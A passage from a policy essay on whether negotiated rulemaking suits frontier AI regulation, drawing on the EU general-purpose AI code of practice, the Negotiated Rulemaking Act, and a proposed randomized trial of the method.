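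This is very fast by the standards of American rulemaking. Companies had about three weeks with the final text before the duties took effect on August 2, although the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The deadline had force because the Act let the Commission write common rules itself if the code was not ready or not good enough by August, so developers that disliked the code had to consider what might replace it.

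The final text has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. It requires signatories to write a safety framework, assess risks such as loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

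While the code was being drafted, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the big model providers had privileged access. The providers got dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had only large online meetings and written comments. The workshops had a practical purpose, since the providers would have to carry out the commitments and knew what was feasible. The critics also disliked some changes to the drafts, such as the third draft's moving large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks to consider. That change fits the complaint but doesn't prove it, because some of the experts may have thought from the start that the code should concentrate on catastrophes. Without a record of who asked for what at the workshops, an outsider can't tell whether the providers' access led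 to the change.

The code shows that a mixed group can produce a detailed text on frontier safety within a year. Doing so required neutral drafters, a fallback that the companies could not control, and permission for companies to stay out. A binding American rule could copy the first two, but it could not let companies stay out, as Meta did.

### Would frontier AI pass the Act's test?

Frontier AI developers seem ideal for negotiated rulemaking because the few companies that would bear nearly all the duties could negotiate together. But the Negotiated Rulemaking Act requires agencies to consider every interest that the rule would significantly affect. The July text of the FRONTIER Act targets incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and anyone could be a victim.

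A regulator could give committee seats to biosecurity specialists, network defenders, state emergency officials, unions and independent testing laboratories. They would bring knowledge that the developers lack or would rather not disclose. But none of them could bargain for the public as a trade association does for its members, and the laboratories might depend on the developers for access to models. Schuck and Kochevar respond to this kind of worry by noting that a negotiated rule must still survive public comment and court review. That protection is limited because agencies find it much easier to drop a requirement after the proposal than to add one, so a test that the committee left out would probably stay out.

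The other problem is that the Act requires unanimity by default, so one developer could block any text. The committee can adopt a lower bar only if every member agrees. The companies do not all want the same thing, which may help outsiders find allies but makes full agreement less likely. Any agreed text could end up close to what the least willing company already does.

There is not enough time to use a negotiating committee for the first round of rules. The Clinton administration praised negotiation in its report to Congress but warned that deadlines shorter than two years might prevent its use. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days, one day more than the Chicago drawbridge rulemaking took.

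A committee would make more sense for narrow questions that come back every year, such as what counts as a reportable incident or how much a developer may change a model before it has to test the model again. The cyber incident rule stalled over definitions like these, which a dozen engineers, incident responders and outside testers might have settled in a few weeks. A committee should not decide how much risk of mass death is acceptable, because the developers on it would be trading away other people's safety.

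Schuck and Kochevar suggest bringing the same participants back for several rounds, as labor negotiators do. That would suit yearly revisions because participants wouldn't have to spend the first month learning the subject. But it could also make the outsiders too comfortable. Some of EPA's negotiators said that the longer they worked together, the more a successful result mattered to them. Replacing a third of the members each year would help. So would paying the smaller groups, which the 1990 Act allows under certain conditions.

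### What a fair trial would measure

All the American comparisons are flawed because agencies chose which rules to negotiate. A fair trial would pair rules of similar difficulty that suit a committee, then randomly choose one from each pair to negotiate. It would time both rules from when staff began work until the duty became binding, and keep rules in the negotiated group even if talks failed.

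Lawsuits would be a poor main measure for a trial of negotiated rulemaking. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 35 to 20 percent in the share of rules challenged in court, a trial would need roughly 140 rules in each group. That total is more than four times the 67 negotiations that agencies announced between 1983 and 1996, and an AI regulator would never write that many rules. Several agencies could pool their rules, or researchers could use measures that give more information about each rule, such as days taken, staff hours and what each participant spent.

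The content of the requirements matters more, and it can be tested. Independent evaluators could try the requirements on models with known dangerous abilities, without knowing which requirements came from a committee. A requirement that lets such a model through is a bad one, even if the negotiators were satisfied with it. Repeating the test a year later with newer models would show whether either procedure had produced a rule that lasts. The evaluators should also ask people who had no seat on the committee, such as hospital staff and small developers, what it missed, before the rule is published in the *Federal Register*.
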